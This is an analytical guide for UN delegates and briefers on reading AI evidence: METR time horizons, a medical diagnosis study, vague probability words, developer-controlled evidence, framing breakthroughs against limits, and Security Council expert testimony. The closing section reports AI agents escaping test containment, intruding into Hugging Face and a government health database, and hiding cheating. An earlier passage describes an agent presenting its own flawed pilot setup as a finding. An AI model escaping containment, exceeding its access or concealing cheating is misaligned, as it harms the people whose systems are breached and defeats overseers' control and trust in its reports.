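If 17 hours doubles every four months, it becomes 136 hours after a year, or more than three working weeks. Doubling every seven months gives 56 hours, or less than a week and a half of work. Two delegates could both cite the UN report correctly and expect very different agents in 2027.

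The growth rate is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is because if every task takes humans half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same.

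Equal growth in time horizon need not mean equal growth in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The sheet's two-year comparison starts at 10 minutes, so about a quarter of its doublings fall below 30 minutes, where progress is easier.

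### The latest horizon and ordinary work

The fact sheet was out of date by the autumn. On 20 November METR published a new version of its chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. METR added longer tasks for the new chart, and the times people need for most of these are estimates. Because the tasks changed, dividing the November figure by the May one would not give a reliable growth rate.

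METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

In October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the OpenAI staff research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They finished 35% of the four-to-eight-hour jobs, up from 13%, according to OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR's curve for GPT-5 predicts similar rates, about 44% at three hours and 31% at six. So the agents of October 2026 did about as well on OpenAI's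 everyday work as GPT-5 had done on METR's tidier tasks more than a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but it helps estimate the difference between capability and ordinary use.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a stronger conclusion from company data. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Those ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam compares the company data with horizons inferred from a different index rather than measured by METR, and because some jobs in a real workplace may be impossible for anyone. But he is right that a briefing should not present METR's horizon as the amount of office work an agent can take over. Success rates at OpenAI also at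 least doubled in seven months, so the company data give a delegate little reason to think progress has stalled.

With these corrections, the sheet's claim could read:

> In May 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that the best AI agent it had tested would succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer at least 16 hours. The test cannot reliably measure performance on longer tasks. The length of task that the best agents complete about half the time has doubled about every four months since 2023. Agents do worse on everyday work than on these tasks.

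That is 59 words against the institute's 60 or so, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving the conditions out.

### The medical comparison

The Future of Life Institute writes, under "AI opportunities and implications", that AI systems scored 85.5% on complex medical case studies, "versus 20% for unaided doctors". The note cites the medicine chapter of Stanford's AI Index. The original study is *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft.

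The researchers used 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching. Each case began with a short description of the patient. The doctor or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests one at a time before naming the disease. Another AI model held the full file and revealed only what they asked for. Microsoft's system made one language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the others. It diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in its standard form and 85.5% when the researchers set it up for accuracy with less regard to cost.

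The comparison group was 21 generalist doctors from the United States and Britain, mostly in primary care. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, and they had no colleagues to consult. "Unaided" is therefore accurate, but many delegates will take it to mean only "without AI". In practice, a family doctor with a patient this puzzling would read about the case and refer the patient to a specialist.

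The ban was fair for Microsoft's purpose, which was to compare what doctors and machines could do by themselves. A gap of more than 60 percentage points is also too large to dismiss, and where no specialist is within reach, the realistic alternative to the machine may be a generalist working alone. But the study didn't measure how doctors do with their usual resources, so the size of the gap in a normal hospital is unknown.

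All the patients in the study had a serious and unusual condition, unlike most people who visit a doctor. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might also wrongly diagnose them in healthy people. The study could not test for this because it included no healthy patients.

A delegate could safely say: "In a 2025 study by Microsoft, its AI system diagnosed up to 85.5% of very hard published cases. General doctors who were not allowed to look anything up or consult anyone diagnosed 20%." A health ministry that wants to buy such a system would then know to ask for a trial with its own doctors and ordinary patients.

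### Words such as "likely" and "may"

Many claims in a briefing are forecasts, and writers often give their probability in words instead of numbers. The IPCC has for years used fixed definitions for these words in its reports, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. The pattern was similar in every sample.

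The remedy was to print the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish between terms. Readers in different languages also agreed more with each other. This agreement matters at the UN, where a delegate may read a summary in Arabic or Chinese and then negotiate with someone who read it in English. The participants were not diplomats, and people who read official documents for a living might do better. But printing the numbers takes so little effort that there is no reason to wait for a study of delegates.

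The UN Scientific Panel's summary uses "may", "could" and "will likely" without giving them numerical meanings. For example, it states that the gap between capabilities and the means of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A person who thinks the chance is 1% and a person who thinks it is 60% could both agree with that sentence. When no one has a defensible number, saying so or giving the range of experts' estimates is better than leaving each delegate to supply their own.

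Sometimes a report already contains the numbers needed to make a vague statement precise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that, if the trend continues, agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks. Under the Panel's own doubling times, agents would go from 17-hour tasks in May 2026 to 40-hour tasks, a working week, in 1.2 doublings, or five to nine months. They would reach two-week tasks in nine to sixteen months. For week-long tasks, "by early 2027" would have told delegates more than "soon", and they could have checked it. In November, roughly six months after the May figure, METR reported horizons of about a week.

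### Evidence that comes from developers

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel relies on the kind of evidence it criticises. The Panel complains that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. But the critics argue that the Panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for agents' tasks, and that it doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

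The doubling time is a weak example because METR is not a developer. It recruits its own human testers, keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and has a policy of publishing a horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it trusts. The Panel took its benchmark chart from Epoch AI, an outside research group, but the chart shows the best published scores, some of which may come from developers.

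The Panel could also reply that it was criticising safety tests, where a developer gains if its model looks safe and a misleading result could hide a danger from everyone. But a company that sells AI also gains if its model looks capable, so this reply is only partly convincing. A better one is that developers sometimes publish results that make their products look worse, as OpenAI did when it reported that its agents did less well on its employees' own assignments than on METR's original tasks. Leaving out all material from developers would have removed some of the best evidence that benchmarks overstate everyday performance.

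"Developer-adjacent" is nonetheless a fair description of some of METR's work. Outside testers need access to a model before its release, and developers attach conditions:

| Result | Who produced it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
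| How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Agents' success on OpenAI's own work | OpenAI | Everything |
| Medical diagnosis | Microsoft | Everything |

The conditions of an assessment can greatly affect how far a delegate can rely on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports them. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without pay and signed off on the final wording after Anthropic's review.

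A narrower version of the critics' objection therefore holds. The Panel had good reason to use this evidence, but it should have told readers which figures came from developers, which came from outsiders, and what the developers could change. METR puts this information at the top of its reports, so a briefer can give it in one clause, such as "according to METR, in a text that OpenAI had to approve".

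## Choosing whether to lead with breakthroughs or limits

A briefer who knows the source and conditions of every figure still has to decide which one the delegate reads first. That decision is part of framing, which means choosing what to put first, what to compare it with and what to leave out, without changing the facts. It was unusually hard in late 2026, when test results that appeared within weeks of each other made the same AI systems look like leading physicists or like weak job applicants.

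### Two accurate openings

A briefing for delegates in December 2026 could begin like this:

> In October 2026 an AI agent solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The agent worked without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Several of its answers seemed wrong until the physicists who had set the problems found errors in their own solutions.

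It could also begin like this:

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six leading AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

Both openings are accurate, but a delegate who read only the physics one might expect AI to replace research institutes within a year or two, while one who read only the Epoch one might decide the subject can wait until the next session.

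Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report the physics result in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked physicists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by changing it from five dimensions to four, so that the old answer would not help. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the web and write programs. The researchers ran the test once and graded only the final answers.

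They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which people solve by using known methods to extend a known result. Before a physicist gets such a problem, someone has already chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation, so the test covers only the last stage of the work.

Hong (2026) reports the Epoch result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* That test used a later version of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that solved the physics problems, but Epoch had already tested the original in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that Epoch checks the model's work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's, and that a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored about 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of its work.

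The subject doesn't explain the contrast either. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 whole research projects that 42 physicists had already completed, taking about 270 days each on average. The agent received the sort of instructions a senior scientist gives at the start of a project. It then had up to ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, get results and write a paper. To pass, it had to match the known numerical values and meet every requirement the physicist considered essential. GPT-6 Astra passed 23% of its attempts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27%, or 46 of 168.

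These percentages don't show how AI compares with people, because the physicists had months and the agents had hours. An AI model also did much of the grading, and when experts reviewed GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts, they found nine that the model had wrongly failed. But grading errors can't explain most of the failures. GPT-6 Astra got the numbers right in 39% of its attempts, and in about two in five of those, the research broke an essential requirement.

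A briefer could give the results together, with their conditions:

AI agents are excellent at well-defined calculations and unreliable at open-ended work. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems that each had a single checkable answer and would typically take a world expert a day or less. Given ten hours to research and write up a whole physics project, it passed on 23% of its attempts. On every task in a test by the research group Epoch AI, its work also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff, as did the work of the newest models in November.

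Because the main results all come from one model, a delegate can't attribute the difference to some systems being better than others. The opening sentence also gives the delegate a rule of thumb for claims that aren't in the briefing. But this version is harder to repeat than "49 out of 50", and a delegate with two lines for AI in the report home will probably keep only half of it.

### How real briefings open

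The documents available to delegates in 2026 mostly put performance first. The table compares three of them: the fact sheet that delegations had for the Global Dialogue, the UN Scientific Panel's executive summary, and the summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the UK-commissioned assessment that Bengio chairs.

| Document | First claim about what AI can do | Limits in the same passage |
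|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | Performance at PhD level or higher in many technical fields | A 50% success rate, in one sentence out of eight |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Rapid progress, accelerating in some areas | Five limits in half a sentence, 27 words out of 116 |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Continued improvement, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work | One sentence, on failures at seemingly simple tasks |

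The Panel's five limits are reliability, performance across languages and cultures, dealing with physical systems, complex or multi-step projects, and factual accuracy. The Panel ends the same sentence by returning to progress, which it describes as faster than people typically expect of a technology. It gives no numbers for the limits, but in the next paragraph it reports that AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers use them.

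A few pages later, the Panel explains that language models learn to predict patterns, which makes fluent text easier to produce than factual text, and that users often take confident wording as a sign of accuracy. It adds that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness, so people rely on the same systems for paperwork and for possible diagnoses. A health ministry would want to know this, but a delegate who reads only the summary sees just the words "factual outputs".

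The Panel promises a "balanced" analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism, and its summary gives a lot of space to risks. But describing risks is different from describing limits. A warning that AI could help a novice carry out a cyberattack assumes that the AI is good at cyberattacks. A document can therefore balance benefits and risks and still overstate what the technology can do, because both depend on high capability.

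This also explains why campaigners and companies can both choose to put breakthroughs before limits. The Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of advanced AI, and it follows its claims about performance with a list of risks. OpenAI wants to sell its models. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on long computer tasks, up from 65.7% for the previous model, and took about half the time. Readers have to work out for themselves that the model still missed more than a quarter of the points.

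### What each order gains and costs

Leading with breakthroughs is a quick way to correct outdated beliefs, which many delegates probably hold. The diplomat who described AI to Foloppe as an ever-growing encyclopedia would learn more from the physics result than from any list of failures. Beliefs that were accurate a year ago can also be badly wrong now. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and a newer one now matches on 15.8%. In The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the newer agent's figure is 16.1% and the rise took eight months.

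A briefer could truthfully present even this one result in two ways. They could open with "AI agents can do six times as many freelance jobs as eight months ago" or with "AI agents still fail at five freelance jobs out of six".

The better order depends partly on what the delegates are negotiating. In talks about misuse, it matters what an agent can do at its best, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed once. A ministry that wants to use an agent for its own work needs it to succeed nearly every time. *FrontierPhysics* shows how far apart these can be. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27% of single attempts, but it solved 45% of the projects at least once in three tries. Someone who can recognise a good result and throw away the bad ones therefore has a much more capable tool than someone who has to trust the first answer. (If the attempts had been independent of each other, three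 tries would have solved 62%, so the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same projects.)

The drawback of leading with breakthroughs is that people will reasonably expect a system that does hard things to do easy things as well. We can usually assume this about a person. A physicist who solves 49 out of 50 research problems can be trusted to notice a mistake in the setup of a simple experiment. Hong and colleagues describe what happened when Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot study of other AI models. Astra allowed the models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

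You et al. found similar problems in the physics projects. They and the physicists who set the tasks labelled 143 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, sometimes giving an attempt several labels. In 48% of the failures, the agent did not reason rigorously enough, for instance by checking its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34% it lacked an expert's sense of what mattered, and in 26% it missed or misunderstood instructions. It seldom failed because it lacked physics knowledge. The newer version may be no better at following instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

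Leading with limits guards against this mistake, and against a sales pitch. It also suits delegates whose governments are more likely to buy AI than to build it. But limits go out of date quickly:

- Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. By 12 November OpenAI's AI had proved a famous Yang-Mills problem in the mathematics of particle physics, and physicists whom the company had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version, as Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.
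- Within six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic level, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it. In November Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, which puts it at 82%. The best score in October was about 65%.

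An agreement on AI may take years to negotiate and is supposed to last for many more. A delegate who learns in one session that agents can't do something may still be relying on that claim two sessions later. The simplest precaution is to give every limit a date and an earlier value, as in "16% of freelance projects in mid-2026, up from 2.5% eight months before". Delegates can then see that agents usually fail but are improving.

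Claims about performance can also go wrong. In June the Future of Life Institute predicted, without giving a date, that on current trends people would soon be unable to write tests that challenge the best systems. Five months later, 42 physicists had designed a test on which the best agent failed nearly three times out of four. The institute's prediction may still prove right.

### The July limits in December

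The Panel's list of July 2026 shows how unevenly limits age. By December one of the five looked dated and another needed rewording.

Factual accuracy is the limit that looks dated. Mollick (2026), who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression of one of the best models, and many people use older or cheaper ones. GPT-6 Astra's pilot study also showed that fewer invented facts don't guarantee sound conclusions. In December a briefer could reasonably say that the best systems seldom make up simple facts but still misinterpret evidence.

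The most has changed on complex projects. By November, METR estimated that agents could complete tasks that take a person roughly a working week about half the time. On the *FrontierPhysics* projects, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing in June, passed 7% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, passed 23%. The Yang-Mills proof was also a complex project. Yet agents still do poorly on many long tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. A more accurate wording for December than the Panel's would be "Agents complete some long projects, mostly ones with a result that a computer can check."

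The limit on reliability held up better. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 of the 56 physics projects at least once, but even on those 25 it failed 29 of its 75 attempts, or 39%.

These tests don't measure the other two limits. All of them took place on computers, so they don't show whether AI now handles physical systems better. For languages and cultures, the Future of Life Institute's figures on the United States and Ethiopia are too old to show how models perform now. A briefer repeating either limit should look for a recent test, or say that the Panel reported it in July. This matters a good deal for languages, because a delegate from Ethiopia may care more about that limit than about any result in physics.

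### Experiments with legislators and politicians

No published trial appears to have given diplomats the same facts about AI in different orders. The nearest experiment tested what gets policymakers' attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and invite them to a webinar. Each office was randomly sent one of six versions of the email. The versions contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and each emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

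Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the background emails, and expert information increased it by 28%. The researchers conclude that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics, regardless of party. Offices responded more in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

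The percentages are relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to a story. "Engagement" meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending the webinar, and in some offices an assistant may have been the one who clicked. A legislator can also click on a story without believing it, though Schiff and Schiff, in their own summary of the study, say the stories were as "persuasive" as expert information. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when AI was a newer subject for most legislators.

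A briefing paper may reach a delegate's inbox with fifty others, so opening with a story is a sensible way to get it read, provided that the story is typical of the model. The physics problems and the botched pilot study would both make good stories about GPT-6 Astra, but a briefer who tells only one of them chooses the delegate's first impression.

Experiments on elected politicians suggest that political experience doesn't protect people against framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected how much risk the politicians accepted, and across the tasks they were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as other citizens. The classic framing task describes the same policy by the lives it would save or by the lives it would lose. A briefer can reword a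 success rate in the same way, as with the freelance projects. However, the politicians were choosing between risky options, while a delegate reading about AI is forming a belief about a technology, and diplomats answer to a capital instead of to voters. The result is a good reason to test framing on delegates, but it can't show how large the effect would be.

Such a test would be easy to run on a training course. Participants would read one of the three openings above, chosen at random, then estimate how likely GPT-6 Astra would be to solve a new physics problem like the 50 in the test, and how likely its work on one of Epoch's tasks would be to meet the staff standard. The results so far suggest answers near 98% and near zero, so the organisers could score the estimates for accuracy, as Friedman did. If a participant who read only the physics opening gave 70% for the Epoch task and the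 work fell short, the Brier score would be 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The combined opening should produce the best scores on the two questions together, and its extra length would be hard to justify if it didn't.

### Definitions as framing

A definition of AI often comes before either the breakthroughs or the limits, and few readers think of it as a choice. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that official definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who make the systems. He compares four of them, starting with two from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

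| Definition | What it says about people and purposes |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", and neither phrase about people or design remains |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", but systems are again "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
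| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or design |

Salvaggio objects in particular to the Panel's statement that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". He thinks it equates data with experience and makes software sound like a person. He considers this wording political because it draws attention to what the system might do and away from the companies that decided how to build it. He connects it to Bengio's concern that AI will act in ways its designers don't anticipate, and argues that warnings about extinction are free advertising for the industry. He also points out that the Panel contradicts its definition in its own report by blaming harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions".

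The Panel does not seem to have published a reply, but it could make several. For example, it could answer Salvaggio's smaller point, that no "human" appears in the definition. The Panel writes in its next sentence that foundation models, the large systems behind most current AI products, learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts, images and code. This acknowledges the people who wrote the training data but not the designers, so his main complaint still holds.

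A better reply is that a definition only has to separate AI from everything else, and rules can assign responsibility afterwards. The EU AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, even though its definition doesn't specify who sets a system's objectives. The older wording, "human-defined objectives", also badly describes a system that picks up an aim in training that nobody intended, and a developer might even argue that the rules don't cover such a system.

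A warning can be good advertising for an AI company and still be true. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence is also unlikely to be an attempt to promote the companies trying to build it.

Salvaggio's argument is more convincing about the rest of the report. The Panel titles two of its findings "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality" and "Artificial intelligence is transforming human rights", making AI the only actor. Its summary warns of "rapid, unchecked deployment" without saying who is deploying what. Criminals appear as users of AI, and companies appear mainly where the Panel discusses how concentrated the industry is. A delegate who reads this may think first about controlling the systems and only later about what to require of their developers.

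He also observes that the Panel tends to illustrate harms with language models and benefits with other kinds of AI. This is broadly true of the executive summary. Its main examples of benefits include AlphaFold and breast cancer detection, while its examples of harm include chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs. The Panel does distinguish general-purpose systems from those built for one task, but only after the summary. A delegate could easily conclude that the same technology predicts protein structures and reinforces false beliefs, and that a country has to accept both or neither.

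Nobody seems to have tested whether a definition changes what delegates propose. A briefer can still address the objection easily by writing "AI systems are machine systems that companies and other developers design, train and release" before describing what the systems do. This definition makes clear to delegates whom a rule could apply to, without implying anything about how capable or dangerous the systems are.

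## Choosing expert witnesses and weighing their testimony

Delegates can reread a document and follow up its sources, but they usually hear a witness only once. The best-documented expert testimony on AI comes from outside specialists who addressed the UN Security Council at four meetings between July 2023 and September 2026. The Council publishes verbatim records of its meetings, so anyone can compare an expert's claims with how states used them an hour later.

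### How a witness reaches the Council

The Council's fifteen members take turns as president for a month each. Presidents often hold what diplomats call a signature event on a subject they care about. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the July 2023 meeting as one of the UK's signature events and the Council's first formal meeting on AI.

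The president chooses the topic, proposes the experts and writes a concept note to guide the discussion. Rule 39 of its procedure allows the Council to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. A member can object and force a vote, but none did in July 2023 or December 2024.

| Meeting | President | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
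| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
| September 2026 | France | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |

At least six of these nine people worked for AI companies when they spoke, including Li, who ran the start-up World Labs alongside her post at Stanford. All except Zeng worked for organisations based in North America. Delegates from Africa and Latin America have therefore heard no AI researcher based in their own region at these meetings.

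A meeting's concept note affects what the experts talk about. The UK's ambassador circulated one for the first meeting (Woodward 2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*), and the UN issued it on 17 July, the day before the experts spoke. Its three guiding questions were how to promote safe AI, how to use AI in UN peace work and how to prevent AI from making conflicts worse. None was about what AI could do. In December 2024 the Americans asked, among other things, how to avoid a "patchwork" of rules that could hamper innovation, according to Security Council Report's preview of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*. LeCun ended his testimony by asking governments to unify their rules so that they don't hinder open-source AI. He may have been answering the Americans' question, or they may have invited him because they expected that answer.

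The meetings are also short. The July 2023 meeting fit 18 speeches into 130 minutes, or about seven minutes each. The September 2025 debate ran just over three hours, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Nobody cross-examines the experts. In July 2023 each of them gave one speech, then the fifteen members read out statements, and the president closed the meeting without giving the experts the floor again. In December 2024 Li, who had joined by video, apologised at the end of her speech for having to leave before the meeting ended. A state that doubted something she had said could only have put its doubt on the record, without getting an answer from her.

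### July 2023: Clark and Zeng

Clark's speech in the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) is about 1,100 words long and covers all three things a delegate would want to know. On present capability, he said AI systems could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. He also claimed that anyone with the money and data could easily make an "artificial expert" in a chosen field. For the future, he expected more powerful systems, probably still controlled by companies. On uncertainty, he compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion, and pointed out that no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems.

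Zeng, by contrast, called current AI, including chatbots, information-processing tools that seem intelligent but have "no real understanding". Yet he thought that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that finding a way to give a superintelligent system reasons to protect people might take decades.

A delegate could reasonably have asked how a tool without understanding can be an "artificial expert". The two statements may be compatible, since a system can give expert answers without understanding them as a person does. But neither man gave a success rate for any system or a probability for any forecast, and no one asked them to.

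The speeches that states gave next showed few signs of the experts' influence. Most members thanked the experts, but only Switzerland attributed a specific point to either by name. It credited Clark with the case for a common framework and quoted Zeng's line that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human". Zeng had been objecting to chatbots that use phrases such as "I think", yet the Swiss ambassador had opened the same speech by quoting a robot's prediction that began "I believe".

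Russia used the experts' testimony to argue against the meeting itself. Its delegate said the briefers had left the impression that AI was at an early stage, with far more unknowns than knowns, and that the Security Council was therefore not an obvious place to discuss it. Brazil also argued from uncertainty, and preferred the General Assembly. Clark had cited the same uncertainty as a reason for governments to start testing AI. Experts who admit uncertainty should therefore explain what they think follows from it, because otherwise other people will draw their own conclusions.

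Mozambique told the Council that AI models had "evolved into self-programming machines" that improve themselves in a continuous loop. Neither expert had said this, and it was not true of the AI models of 2023. Nobody corrected it, although two people at the meeting could have.

How often delegates repeat the experts' points is a poor measure of the experts' influence, because delegates usually arrive with a written statement. Mozambique and Russia both referred to the concept note, which they could read in advance. If a presidency wants states to respond to the evidence, the easiest improvement is to circulate the experts' main claims and sources a week or two before the meeting.

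### December 2024: LeCun and Li

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described AI's limits more specifically than the other early witnesses. According to the United Nations automatic transcript, he said that current systems "do not understand the real world", have no persistent memory and "cannot really reason and plan". He also said that they learn new skills more slowly than people or even animals. He saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or that it significantly increased threats compared with search engines and textbooks.

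LeCun's forecast was far less modest. He said there was "no question" that AI would one day match and surpass human intellectual abilities, and added, "It will not happen tomorrow. Probably over the next decade or two." He said these systems would be very different from those of 2024, and would follow people's instructions and stay under human control.

That punctuation comes from the automatic transcript. In speech, "probably over the next decade or two" could also begin the next sentence, about the systems doing our bidding, and the official record divides the passage differently. The transcript also gives LeCun's name as "Jan Laakmann". Delegates who want to quote a witness should wait for the official record.

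Li talked more about policy than about capability. She mentioned better medical imaging and robots that could search disaster zones, and said much remained unknown about the scale of harms such as bias and disinformation. She gave no dates for future systems, and she asked governments for large public investments and an international research institute.

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who was chairing, spoke next. He told the Council that, "as we've heard," AI can pose "tremendous threats" to peace and security if people misuse it. The Secretary-General had said this, and Li had also warned of misuse, but LeCun had denied that AI had added significantly to existing threats. A delegate who relied on notes from Blinken's speech would have missed this disagreement, the main one of the morning.

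### September 2026: Bengio and three company chiefs

France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio, who spoke first, called the dangers "real and imminent" and told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating.

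The others mostly agreed there was a problem. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei warned of biological weapons and of capabilities growing faster than developers can control them, but also cited a discovery by his company that might lead to a new way of editing genes. He and Altman both asked for common standards for testing AI, which Clark had told the Council three years earlier were missing. Delangue warned against narratives based on fear and science fiction, and argued that the biggest danger was powerful AI held by only a few companies and countries.

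Bengio's account of the summer was easier to check than anything the Council had heard in 2023 or 2024. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed it, and Hugging Face published a timeline of about 17,600 actions over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). One detail needs care. Anthropic reported four similar cases involving its own models and found no attempt at concealment in any of them, so "hide their cheating" doesn't describe every incident. (Anthropic was, of course, judging its own models.)

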